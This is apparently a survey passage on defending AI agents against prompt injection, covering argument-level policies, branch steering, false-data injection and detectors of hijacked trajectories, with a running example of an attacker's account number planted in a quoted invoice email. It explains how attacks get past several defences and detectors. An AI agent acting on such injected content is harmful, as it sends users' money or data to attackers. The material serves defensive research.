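ROPE recognises three kinds of trusted source: the user's request and account identity, content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and the user's own protected records. Before the task starts, a model called the router reads the request and trusted facts about the account, but no tool results. It chooses a rule for each sensitive argument, starting from a table of human-reviewed defaults. For a payment, the rule might accept accounts from the request, a named sender or the user's records. The router can also fix an exact value, or leave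 an argument such as the text of an email unrestricted.

After that, software does the check without a model. It labels each tool result by origin and looks for the proposed value in the accepted sources. The value has to match in full, so a trusted text that mentions `notevil.com` doesn't authorise `evil.com`. Rewording an injection can change which calls the agent attempts, but not whether ROPE allows a given value.

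A value found only in text an attacker could write is guaranteed never to reach an argument with a source rule, as long as the origin labels are accurate, the records are protected and the list of sensitive arguments is complete. Ma and colleagues also prove that the records stay trustworthy while the agent works if every value it writes to them passes a check at least as strict as the one applied when it later uses the value. This check would prevent an assistant from adding an attacker's account to the supplier records and then paying it.

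Whether a rule blocks account 9026 in the Larkfield email depends on the origin labels it uses. The bookkeeper named Larkfield, and the mail system can verify that Larkfield sent the message. A rule that accepts accounts from named senders would therefore accept any account in the email, including 9026, even though an outsider wrote the lines that contain it. Ma and colleagues assume that a verified sender wrote everything in a message, which isn't true of a quoted thread. A rule that accepts only accounts from the firm's records would allow 4471 and block 9026.

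ROPE can also be too strict. In one test, a user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. There was no attack, but the payee's account appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment.

On three of AgentDojo's settings (banking, Slack and travel), the standard attack succeeded against ROPE 3.7% of the time with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 4.6% with Qwen3-235B. Adaptive attacks barely changed these rates, and no attack succeeded in the banking setting. The successful attacks mostly involved text that ROPE doesn't check, such as a hotel recommendation in the agent's reply. ROPE completed about 59% of tasks with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Progent completed about as many of these fairly well-specified tasks, so ROPE's advantage is mainly on tasks that leave more for the agent to find out.

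The router adds one model call per task, but the model has to be capable. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper routers relaxed the default rules too often, which raised the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 0.3% to between 1.6% and 5.8%. Forbidding the routers to relax any default brought the rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper routers, compared with 36.7% with Opus.

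Lim and colleagues propose doing without the router. Tools often return identities in dedicated fields, such as an email's sender, while injected instructions usually arrive in free text. SPILLWAY therefore accepts any recipient the user named. It also accepts one that a read-only tool returned in such a field, unless that recipient also appears in free text. Larkfield's real account would fail this basic test because it appears in the invoice as well as in the supplier records. Further rules, or a model that reviews refusals, could still let the payment through.

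The standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against SPILLWAY with any of three small models, and the defence added less than half a second per task. But SPILLWAY also deletes suspicious text before the agent reads it, and one of its deletion rules matches that attack's template, so the result partly reflects knowledge of the test. When Lim and colleagues replayed injections from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, an average of 0.6% succeeded.

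### Enforcing the policy while the model writes

All the checks described so far act on a finished tool call. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a system for diffusion language models that applies the policy while the model is still writing. These models start with a sequence of noise or blanks and refine the whole sequence over many steps, whereas most language models write one token after another.

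At each step, the model predicts a probability distribution over possible tokens for every position. CoDA takes the most likely draft and finds the tool names and sensitive arguments in it. If the draft contains a forbidden value, CoDA suppresses the tokens that would produce it. Let *p* be the model's prediction and *F* the set of predictions that are compatible with the policy. CoDA replaces *p* with

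*p*′ = the *y* in *F* that minimises KL(*y* ‖ *p*)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *y* departs from *p*. The model's prediction therefore changes only as much as the policy requires. CoDA checks complete values, because restricting each token separately could let the model combine the first half of "Alice" with the second half of "Bob".

The policy comes from the user's request and the tool descriptions and stays fixed throughout the task. Cardei and colleagues compared policies that a model wrote in one attempt with policies that people had checked and revised over several rounds. An adaptive attacker had up to 100 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo. These are the results for DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google:

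| Setting | Attack success, no policy | Attack success, checked policy | Attack success, model-written policy | Utility under attack, no policy | Utility under attack, checked policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% |

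The zeros in the third column are a best case, since Cardei and colleagues used test results to refine some of the checked policies. The guarantee depends on the quality of the policy and covers only the kinds of rule that CoDA can express. An average Slack task took about six seconds with or without the policy, but a workspace task took 18.6 seconds with it and 6.3 without. A model took another five to nine seconds to write a policy, which cost a few cents at most.

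Cardei and colleagues also tried applying the checked policy only at the last refinement step. Attacks still almost never succeeded, but utility under attack fell to 35.5% in the Slack setting and to zero in banking. Enforcing the policy throughout therefore helps mainly by letting the model still produce a useful call when its first draft breaks a rule. Only agents that run on diffusion models can benefit from this, and many of these are weak at using tools. LLaDA-2 Mini, the other model in the main tests, completed at most 42% of tasks under attack in any setting, with or without a policy.

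The banking results show a gap in CoDA that would affect the Larkfield payment. CoDA takes permitted account numbers from the user's request and can match a named payee against earlier transactions. If it finds none, it does not restrict the account. The bookkeeper's request names Larkfield but gives no account number, so if the firm had never paid Larkfield before, a policy that allowed `make_payment` would allow a payment to any account, including the one ending 9026.

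## What a hijacker can still do with permitted actions

Suppose the bookkeeper types, "Please pay the Larkfield Paper invoice that came in this morning, using the account number in the email." In the quoted thread, an outsider has written that Larkfield has changed banks and given the account ending in 9026. The assistant reads the email, finds the order, pays €1,840 to 9026 and sends Larkfield a confirmation. The bookkeeper would have expected these calls in this sequence, and only the account number came from the attacker.

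A tool filter would still allow `make_payment`, and a fixed plan would not specify the account number until the assistant had read the email. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that work across several requests, notes that this kind of attack needs no malicious instruction. The attacker can choose where the money goes even if the agent follows the user's intended steps.

An attacker can do harm with permitted actions by changing a call's arguments. They can also use false facts to influence a choice the plan allows, combine calls that are harmless on their own, or mislead the user through the agent's final answer.

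### Authorising each argument

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call the first of these "within-tool hijacking" and propose a system that checks each argument separately. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission covers one tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and sets a rule for each argument. The rule can require an exact value from the request or a trusted record, require a value that a particular tool returned, or leave the argument unrestricted.

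For the Larkfield payment, the result depends on which rule the model chooses for the account number:

| Permitted source of the account number | Payment to 4471 | Payment to 9026 |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request, which contains no number | Blocked | Blocked |
| The result of `look_up_supplier` | Allowed | Blocked |
| The result of `read_email` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anything | Allowed | Allowed |

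The bookkeeper's wording points to the third row, where ToolFence would let the attacker's number through.

Ordinary software checks every call against these permissions. A call *c* may run under a permission *γ* only if

stage(*c*, *γ*) ∧ tool(*c*, *γ*) ∧ arguments(*c*, *γ*) ∧ uses left(*γ*) > 0

A permission covers a call only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool matches, every restricted argument follows its rule, and the permission has a use left. The last condition prevents the assistant from paying Larkfield twice. Tool results can supply values but can't create permissions. If the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, a separate model reviews it and may grant a new, narrow permission.

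Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These are the attack success rates for agents running Alibaba's Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Attacks | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB | Text in tool results and in memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks over many steps | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

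On AgentDojo, 85 of the 609 combinations of user task and injected task were within-tool attacks. Without an attack, the agent completed 66.3% of AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 64.3% with ToolFence and 43.1% with CaMeL. On a sample of these tasks, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and almost 13 times as long with CaMeL.

Li, Cao and Xiao removed parts of ToolFence in turn and ran the ASB attacks against Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no defence, 24.0% with ToolFence but without its argument rules, and 5.1% with the full system. Without the option to grant new permissions, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the full system, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

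The AgentLAB result shows that the main weakness is false information spread over several records. An attacker can use it to make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission. The AgentDojo attacks were also standard texts, so the zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence of how well ToolFence stops attackers who adapt to it.

### False facts

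A model can be good at refusing injected instructions and still act on injected false data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested injected text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender or the result of an earlier tool call. In an extended version of AgentDojo, against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and false data 49.1%.

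Most defences were much less effective against false data than against injected instructions. A filter trained to recognise injections caught none of the 108 false-data attacks but about a third of the injected instructions. False-data attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time against a plan-then-execute system and 22.2% of the time against Progent. Only CaMeL in its strictest mode, which also tracks how data influences decisions, stopped every attack. The agent completed 36.5% of tasks in that mode, compared with 86.5% when undefended.

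Approval prompts didn't reliably help either. Choi and colleagues also attacked three coding agents that ask before running a command. The agents displayed reasoning that relied on the false data, so the harmful command looked justified to the user.

An outsider can also use false facts to influence which branch of a plan an agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, calls this "branch steering". These agents' plans must cover whatever a page might show, and about half the steps are fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion. An invoice plan might similarly tell the assistant to pay the account on file, or the account in the email if Larkfield has changed banks. If the outsider falsely claimed that Larkfield had changed banks, the assistant would pay the account in the email and still be following the approved plan.

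*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes COBRA, a system that limits which sites the agent may contact on each branch, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. COBRA sets these limits before the agent sees any web content. It enforces them on outgoing network requests, because the effect of a mouse click can't be determined from the click alone. If the task needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it during planning. The bookkeeper would therefore have to provide Larkfield's new account number before the assistant opened the email.

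The accompanying benchmark has 101 tasks in nine fields, including bank transfers and warehouse logistics. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a fixed-plan system without these limits, and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of the fixed-plan system's utility. But an attack counts as successful only when the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point, so a lie that leads to a bad choice within the limits would not count.

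COBRA also needs a description of each site's operations. On WASP, all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of allowed sites, but it blocked all 14 when it had these descriptions. It still can't evaluate the meaning of free text in an allowed comment, or check a price that the shop's checkout request doesn't include.

The limits also reduce how many general computer tasks an agent completes. An ordinary agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 desktop tasks, and COBRA with the same model completed 38.8%. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the drop to how hard it is to plan for a screen the planner can't see.

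### Harmful combinations of harmless calls

The assistant may need to read a supplier contract to check a price and to send Larkfield an email. If it reads a competitor's contract and emails the prices to Larkfield, both calls use permitted tools and the recipient is legitimate. *STAC* (2025) studies attacks in which each call passes a safety check but the sequence causes harm. Jiang and colleagues include such sequences in AgentLAB, using tasks that an agent would refuse if asked directly. *AGATE* (2026), a defence based on provenance, locates the problem in the order of the calls, their arguments and what the user authorised.

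Checking each call separately can't catch this, so the software has to keep a record of what happened earlier. FIDES does this with secrecy labels, which would stop the competitor's prices from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read them. ToolFence instead records the stage of the task and how many times the agent has used each permission.

Li, Cao and Xiao tested this memory on 285 unauthorised calls. The software accepted 89% of them when it checked only the tool, and 81% when it also checked where the arguments came from. The rate fell to 41% with a check on the stage and to under 2% with a limit on uses. Every version accepted all 227 legitimate calls. But the researchers had added calls designed to break the stage and use limits, so the last two reductions partly reflect how they built the test. Memory of stages also doesn't help if the permissions allow the harmful sequence, as they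 might if the bookkeeper had asked the assistant to compare contracts and then write to Larkfield.

### Where an action goes and what it contains

The main check in Lim and colleagues' SPILLWAY covers only an action's target, such as an email's recipient or a payment's account, not its content. SPILLWAY's deletion rules handle suspicious text.

The check can refuse a legitimate call, such as one that sends a report to an address the user told the agent to take from meeting notes. SPILLWAY lets a local model reconsider the refusal, unless the call's target appeared in the text removed by the deletion step. Without the deletion step, this model approved a transfer to the attacker's account in a task where the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill". With it, the refusal was final because the account appeared in the deleted text.

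One rule deletes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. It could remove the outsider's lie about Larkfield, but also a supplier's genuine notice. Lim and colleagues tested this rule and a related one on two new sets of 144 attacked banking cases. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded in the set written to defeat another defence, and none succeeded in the other set.

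Across three models and AgentDojo's four settings, agents that were not under attack completed 52.2% of tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0% without it. Under the standard attack, they completed more tasks with SPILLWAY (47.4%) than without it (41.7%), probably because a model that never reads the injection keeps working on the user's task.

The guarantee doesn't cover harmful content sent to a legitimate target, so SPILLWAY's target check would not stop the email that gives Larkfield a competitor's prices. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can write only free text. But the address of anyone who emails the firm appears in the sender field, which SPILLWAY normally accepts as a source of addresses. Lim and colleagues tested 126 cases in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked against the undefended agent. SPILLWAY blocked it, but one attack is too little evidence to judge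 this risk.

### Misleading answers

An attacker may not need the agent to act. Suppose the bookkeeper asks, "Which account should I pay the Larkfield invoice to?", the hijacked assistant answers "9026", and the bookkeeper types that into the bank's website. The money would go to 9026 even if the assistant had no payment tool. A policy on tool calls wouldn't check the payment, because the bookkeeper makes it.

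Sequeira and colleagues exclude such attacks, such as a false email summary or a phishing link in the agent's reply, from the scope of their defence, Agent-Sentry. SPILLWAY removes some injected recommendations from final answers, but its guarantee doesn't cover them. Choi and colleagues added rules to CaMeL for data that reaches the final answer, so its strict mode covers these attacks, with the loss of utility described above.

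Showing the source of each important value would take less work. If the reply showed that 9026 came from a quoted email and that the firm's records list 4471, the bookkeeper would have a reason to pause. Software outside the model would need to add this note, because a misled model might describe the email as a supplier record.

### What restriction costs

Many defences appear to barely reduce task completion on AgentDojo because most of its tasks are predictable. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan, a much stricter count than the one Costa and colleagues made for FIDES. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can make the agent ignore every instruction in a tool result with little effect on task completion.

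AgentDyn has 60 user tasks across shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one third-party instruction, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. The average task takes 7.1 steps and offers 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Combining the user tasks with 28 injected tasks gives 560 attack cases. The attacker can write only in plausible places, such as an advertisement on a web page.

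These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Marking untrusted text in the prompt | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, a filter for injected text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, a plan that a model can revise | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL can't add a login step that it learns about from a web page. It completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison either. The tool filter often removed a tool that the agent needed later. Over long tasks, mistakes in the permissions built up until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

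Two features of the test probably make the restrictive defences look worse. Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping. In practice, a firm could let the agent ask. The models were also fairly old, and a better model might write more accurate policies. Progent completed 25.0% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Later defences reduce task completion less. In tests by Lim and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini, agents under attack completed an average of 44.8% of AgentDyn tasks with SPILLWAY and 38.5% with ROPE. No attack sent an action to an unauthorised target under SPILLWAY, but someone first had to specify what each benchmark tool does and which of its arguments are targets. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports attack success rates of at most 0.63% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn for its authorisation system,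 with competitive utility.

Sequeira and colleagues question how much open-ended behaviour most agents need. They argue that companies build agents for particular uses, so developers can remove unusual combinations of actions without much loss. For example, an email agent rarely needs to forward a message and then delete it, and that sequence could indicate an attacker trying to hide what they did.

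This is a good answer to the AgentDyn results for a firm whose assistant only pays invoices, since the firm can write down the few steps involved. But it doesn't solve the Larkfield problem. Paying an invoice is about as narrow as a task can be, and the attacker only needs to control the one argument that the bookkeeper left for the email to supply. Sequeira and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. They also criticise benchmark requests that leave sensitive arguments entirely to untrusted text, and built a larger test set whose requests specify more of these arguments.

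### When the user delegates the decision

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of a request matters. It sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specifies the action and all its details. In the second, the user names the action but leaves a detail to outside content, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt". In the third, the user leaves the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

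Against an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the action was open, and between 43% and 64% in the other two groups. Filters didn't remove the difference. When Ma, Li and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defended agent, the attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time for open actions and 17.3% for fully specified tasks. An attacker who can add an item to a to-do list doesn't have to make the item look like an instruction to an AI.

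Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group. On many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so the agent couldn't carry out the attacker's action or the user's.

There is a reason why no policy can do better with the same information. Let *u* be the user's request, *k* the information the firm trusts, *o* the untrusted text the agent has read, and *a* the proposed call. A policy is a function

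π(*u*, *k*, *o*, *a*) = allow or block

Larkfield may have changed banks and written the line giving the account ending 9026, or an attacker may have written the same line. If nothing the firm trusts shows who wrote it, all four inputs are identical in both cases, so π must give the same answer. Allowing the payment sends money to the attacker if the attacker wrote the line, and blocking it leaves Larkfield unpaid if Larkfield did.

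A more capable model or a human reviewer given the same four inputs would face the same problem. The defence in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* is therefore not meant to cover requests to follow whatever an outside text asks. The problem is smaller when the user delegates only a detail and trusted information limits its possible values.

Further information helps if it differs between the two situations and the attacker can't forge it. A verified list of payees meets both conditions if someone confirms each change with the supplier through a known contact. A mail system that recorded who wrote each part of a thread would at least show that the line about 9026 didn't come from Larkfield. The bookkeeper could also supply the account number, as COBRA would require, but this would help only if they got it from somewhere other than the email.

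A value supplied by the user can still be unsafe. In the test of 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence with all its checks accepted five, all from one banking task. The user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", and ToolFence treats the user's request as a trusted source. Nothing in the agent's record would have revealed the fraud, though a phone call to the landlord could have.

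## Detectors that learn the pattern of a hijacked trajectory

If the bookkeeper tells the assistant to take the account number from the email, a policy may allow the payment to 9026. A program called a detector can still search the firm's record of the run for signs of a hijacking. Most of the detectors in this section check a run after it has finished, so they can't prevent the payment, but a firm that learns of it the same day has a better chance of getting the money back.

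Developers can train a detector in two ways. They can give it only normal runs, so that it learns what the agent usually does and flags departures. Or they can give it labelled examples of hijacked and clean runs, so that it learns what distinguishes them. For a trajectory τ, the two kinds of detector roughly estimate

*s*₁(τ) = −log *p*(τ | clean)

*s*₂(τ) = log *p*(τ | hijacked) − log *p*(τ | clean)

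where *p*(τ | clean) is the probability of seeing τ in a clean run. None of the detectors below calculates these probabilities directly, but the formulas show what each approach can get wrong. A clean run in which the assistant does something rare gets a high *s*₁, which causes a false alarm. Its *s*₂ can still be low if hijacked runs rarely look like that either. A hijacked run that resembles everyday work gets a low *s*₁, so the first kind of detector misses it. The second kind can catch it, but only if the training examples resemble what attackers do.

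Any firm that logs its agent's work has records of normal runs, though it has to assume that none of them contains an unnoticed hijacking. Labelled hijackings are much scarcer, so researchers stage attacks in test environments or have a language model write hijacked trajectories.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested whether training a detector on clean sessions first reduces the number of labels it needs, and found that it did not. The data were 605 clean and 3,797 attacked sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random clean one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With all the labels, a network trained first on clean sessions reached 0.939, and one trained only on labelled data reached 0.944. With a tenth of the labels, the first network reached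 0.686 and the second 0.800.

### Rules drawn from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that derives rules from logs of normal tool calls. The system needs only the order of the calls and each tool's inputs and outputs, all of which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

TraceAegis's main example is a clinic's agent that reads a patient's symptoms and finds the right departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it might consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. A detector that memorised whole sequences could flag one of these orders as abnormal. TraceAegis therefore sorts the tools into levels. A tool that has to run before another goes on a higher level, and tools that can run in either order share a level. TraceAegis then splits each run into short units that follow the levels, such as "extract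 keywords, analyse description, consult orthopaedics".

For each type of unit, a language model summarises the conditions under which it occurred. The resulting rule might be that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis first checks whether a new run's units match the known structure. If they do, it checks whether the conditions hold. It flags the run if either check fails.

In the invoice example, the theft of the contracts would probably fail the structural check, because the assistant doesn't normally email files to someone before paying a supplier. The payment to 9026 would pass that check, since it uses the usual tools in the usual order. The second check could catch it if the rules included the account from earlier Larkfield payments. But if Larkfield really did change banks, that check would also flag the first payment to the new account.

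Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs had a new sequence of calls. The other half were "seen but abnormal", with a familiar sequence but inconsistent content, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

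The table compares TraceAegis with simply asking the same language model to judge each run. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of abnormal runs flagged). The maximum score is 1.

| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
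| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

The "seen but abnormal" runs most resemble the payment to 9026. TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 found 148 of the clinic's 150, while DeepSeek-V3 alone found 113. Most of the benefit came from the levels. Removing them lowered the clinic score with DeepSeek-V3 from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the conditions lowered it to 0.908. About half of the test runs were abnormal, so the precision and recall figures imply that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 flagged about 3% of the clean clinic runs and 7% of the clean purchasing runs.

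In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis found 132 of 140 altered sequences from an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The detection count doesn't show how often the system would interrupt legitimate work.

All three agents follow a fixed workflow. An office assistant that gets a different request every hour would often produce sequences that no earlier run contained, and TraceAegis would flag many of them. The training logs also have to be free of hijacked runs. The method never discards a relationship between tools once it has found one, so a hijacked run's sequence would count as normal from then on.

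### A network that reconstructs normal runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) replaces explicit rules with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from them. If it is trained on normal runs, it should rebuild similar runs well and strange ones badly, so a larger error indicates a stranger run.

A sequence can be perfectly normal and still belong to the wrong task. Trajectory Guard therefore also learns to match each trajectory to the user's request. Let *t* be the numbers that represent a task, *s* those for its own trajectory and *s*′ those for a trajectory from another task. With *d* as distance, training minimises

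*L* = max(0, *d*(*t*, *s*) − *d*(*t*, *s*′) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

The first term is zero once the wrong trajectory is at least 1 further from the task than the right one.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good trajectories from two public collections, then used GPT-5 to create anomalies for testing by inserting one to three wrong steps into other good trajectories. In one altered run, a telephone customer wants to check roaming charges and upgrade a phone, but the agent also searches for new applications to download. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. On validation data, task matching alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92. Standard methods that average all the steps of a run scored at most 0.69, because the average hides a single odd step.

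The best language model judge in the comparison, Gemini Flash 1.5, scored slightly higher than Trajectory Guard across the two collections (0.95 against 0.92). But Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per run, while the fastest judge took 557, so Trajectory Guard is fast enough that a firm could check every plan before the agent carries it out.

The inserted steps are mistakes, not attacks. In Advani's other tests, the detector flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from RAS-Eval and 92% of the 184 failure logs in Who&When. Neither set contained normal runs, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

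The method also uses some labelled examples, because Advani chose the threshold for flagging a run using trajectories that GPT-5 had altered. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies written by a language model risks circularity. The method also does worse on longer runs, since the network compresses every run into 128 numbers. F1 was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

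### A collection with a label on every step

The letters B, I, H and F used for the invoice runs come from AgentDrift, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain built for training detectors of the second kind. The dataset contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories with 71,024 labelled steps and covers email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work.

| Kind of trajectory | Number | Should a detector flag it? |
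|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4,000 | No |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | Yes |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | Yes |
| Delayed execution | 900 | Yes |
| Resisted injection | 1,500 | No |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | No |

A hard negative is a legitimate run that resembles an attack. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread for two colleagues. One email contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. Both could come from an injection, but the audit address belongs to the user's company and every action fits what the user asked for.

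A detector that reacts to alarming text tends to raise false alarms on hard negatives and resisted injections. Pinjari and Saint-Germain searched the collection for 26 suspicious terms, such as "security notice" and "transfer". At least one appeared in 97% of the hard negatives and 95% of the resisted injections, but in only 71% of the successful attacks.

The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote every trajectory and its labels, following separate instructions for each kind of trajectory. Software then rejected trajectories that used unavailable tools or had an invalid structure. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked 1,200 trajectories by hand and found the labels correct in 99.6% of them. They also asked Llama to review the whole collection, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content, which is the same mistake the hard negatives were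 meant to expose in detectors.

To check that the collection wasn't too easy, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of each run, including the number of steps, the number of recipients outside the user's known contacts and organisation, and the number of suspicious words. The classifier found 55.4% of the attacks. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, but only 23.1% of delayed executions and 8.2% of partial hijacks. It also flagged 10.5% of clean runs, a slightly higher rate than for partial hijacks.

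The classifier fails on these runs because its features describe the run as a whole, and one or two hijacked steps barely change them. About a fifth of the attacks contained no outside recipient, outside web address or suspicious word. A detector can find those only by comparing the agent's actions with the task.

### How DriftNet reads a trajectory

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that uses the order of the agent's steps. It first writes each step as one line of text containing the tool's name, the agent's reasoning, the arguments and the result. An existing sentence-encoding language model then turns this line into a list of 768 numbers, *e*ₜ, which roughly represents what the step is about.

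DriftNet also compares the arguments with the user's known contacts, because the text alone doesn't show whether a recipient is a colleague or a stranger. This adds four numbers, *w*ₜ, which record whether the arguments contain an email address, whether any address is external, how many external addresses there are, and whether there is an external web address. In the loan example, the result of the fee lookup contains the false policy, but the agent's action is still harmless, so *w*ₜ is (0, 0, 0, 0). At the next step the agent registers the outsider as a beneficiary, and *w*ₜ becomes (1, 1, 0.33, 0).

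A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, then processes all the steps together. For each step it produces a new list of numbers, *h*ₜ, that also reflects the steps before and after it. The detector needs this context when execution is delayed, because it has to connect a payment, for example, with an email that the agent read several steps earlier.

DriftNet has two outputs. The first averages the *h*ₜ over the whole run and converts the result into a probability that the run was hijacked:

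*P*(hijacked) = σ(*g*(mean of *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ))

where *g* is a small network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The second output labels each step B, I, H or F based on its own *h*ₜ. Training minimises the errors of both outputs together, with extra weight on the rare F steps.

The sentence encoder stays fixed, so training adjusts fewer than two million parameters. This makes DriftNet far smaller than a language model judge. It can also check agents that run on closed models.

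Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 trajectories whose tasks didn't appear in the training data. They retrained the simple classifier on the same split of the data, so its figures differ from the earlier ones.

| Share of runs flagged | Simple classifier | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 17.1% | 93.2% |
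| Clean | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted injection | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet's F1 was 0.983, against 0.678 for the simple classifier. In 98.7% of the attacked trajectories, it also identified the exact step where the injection entered. A more sensitive threshold on the old features couldn't have produced this result, because it would have increased false alarms along with detections.

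The payment to 9026 would still be hard to detect, because the four contact features cover email and web addresses but not bank accounts. All four would be zero at the payment step, so DriftNet would have to rely on the text. Of the 12 attacks it missed in the test, 8 were delayed executions, and in 11 the contact features did not register the hijacked actions. One agent froze a bank card, for example, and another moved an email to a different folder.

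### Warnings about the synthetic data

Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 26 of DriftNet's errors. In 9 of the 12 missed attacks, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, so the generated data was at least partly at fault. DriftNet assigned an attack probability below 12% to 11 of the missed attacks and above 99% to most of the false alarms. Moving the threshold would therefore correct few of the errors, and the probability isn't a reliable measure of how certain an alert is.

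A bigger problem is that the collection contains clues unrelated to hijacking. Because of how the generation jobs ran, most of the fictional users outside the email tasks appear in only one kind of trajectory. A lookup table of which users appeared in attacks classified 86.9% of the test trajectories correctly without using any information about the actions. DriftNet's input includes the users' names, so it could have learned some of the same associations.

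Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that this can't explain how DriftNet finds the injection step, since the user is the same at every step of a run. But the injection's position is also predictable. It comes at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, and at step 2 in all but three of the 2,400 other attacks. Knowing only which pattern an attack followed is therefore enough to name the right step about 95% of the time, which makes the 98.7% less impressive.

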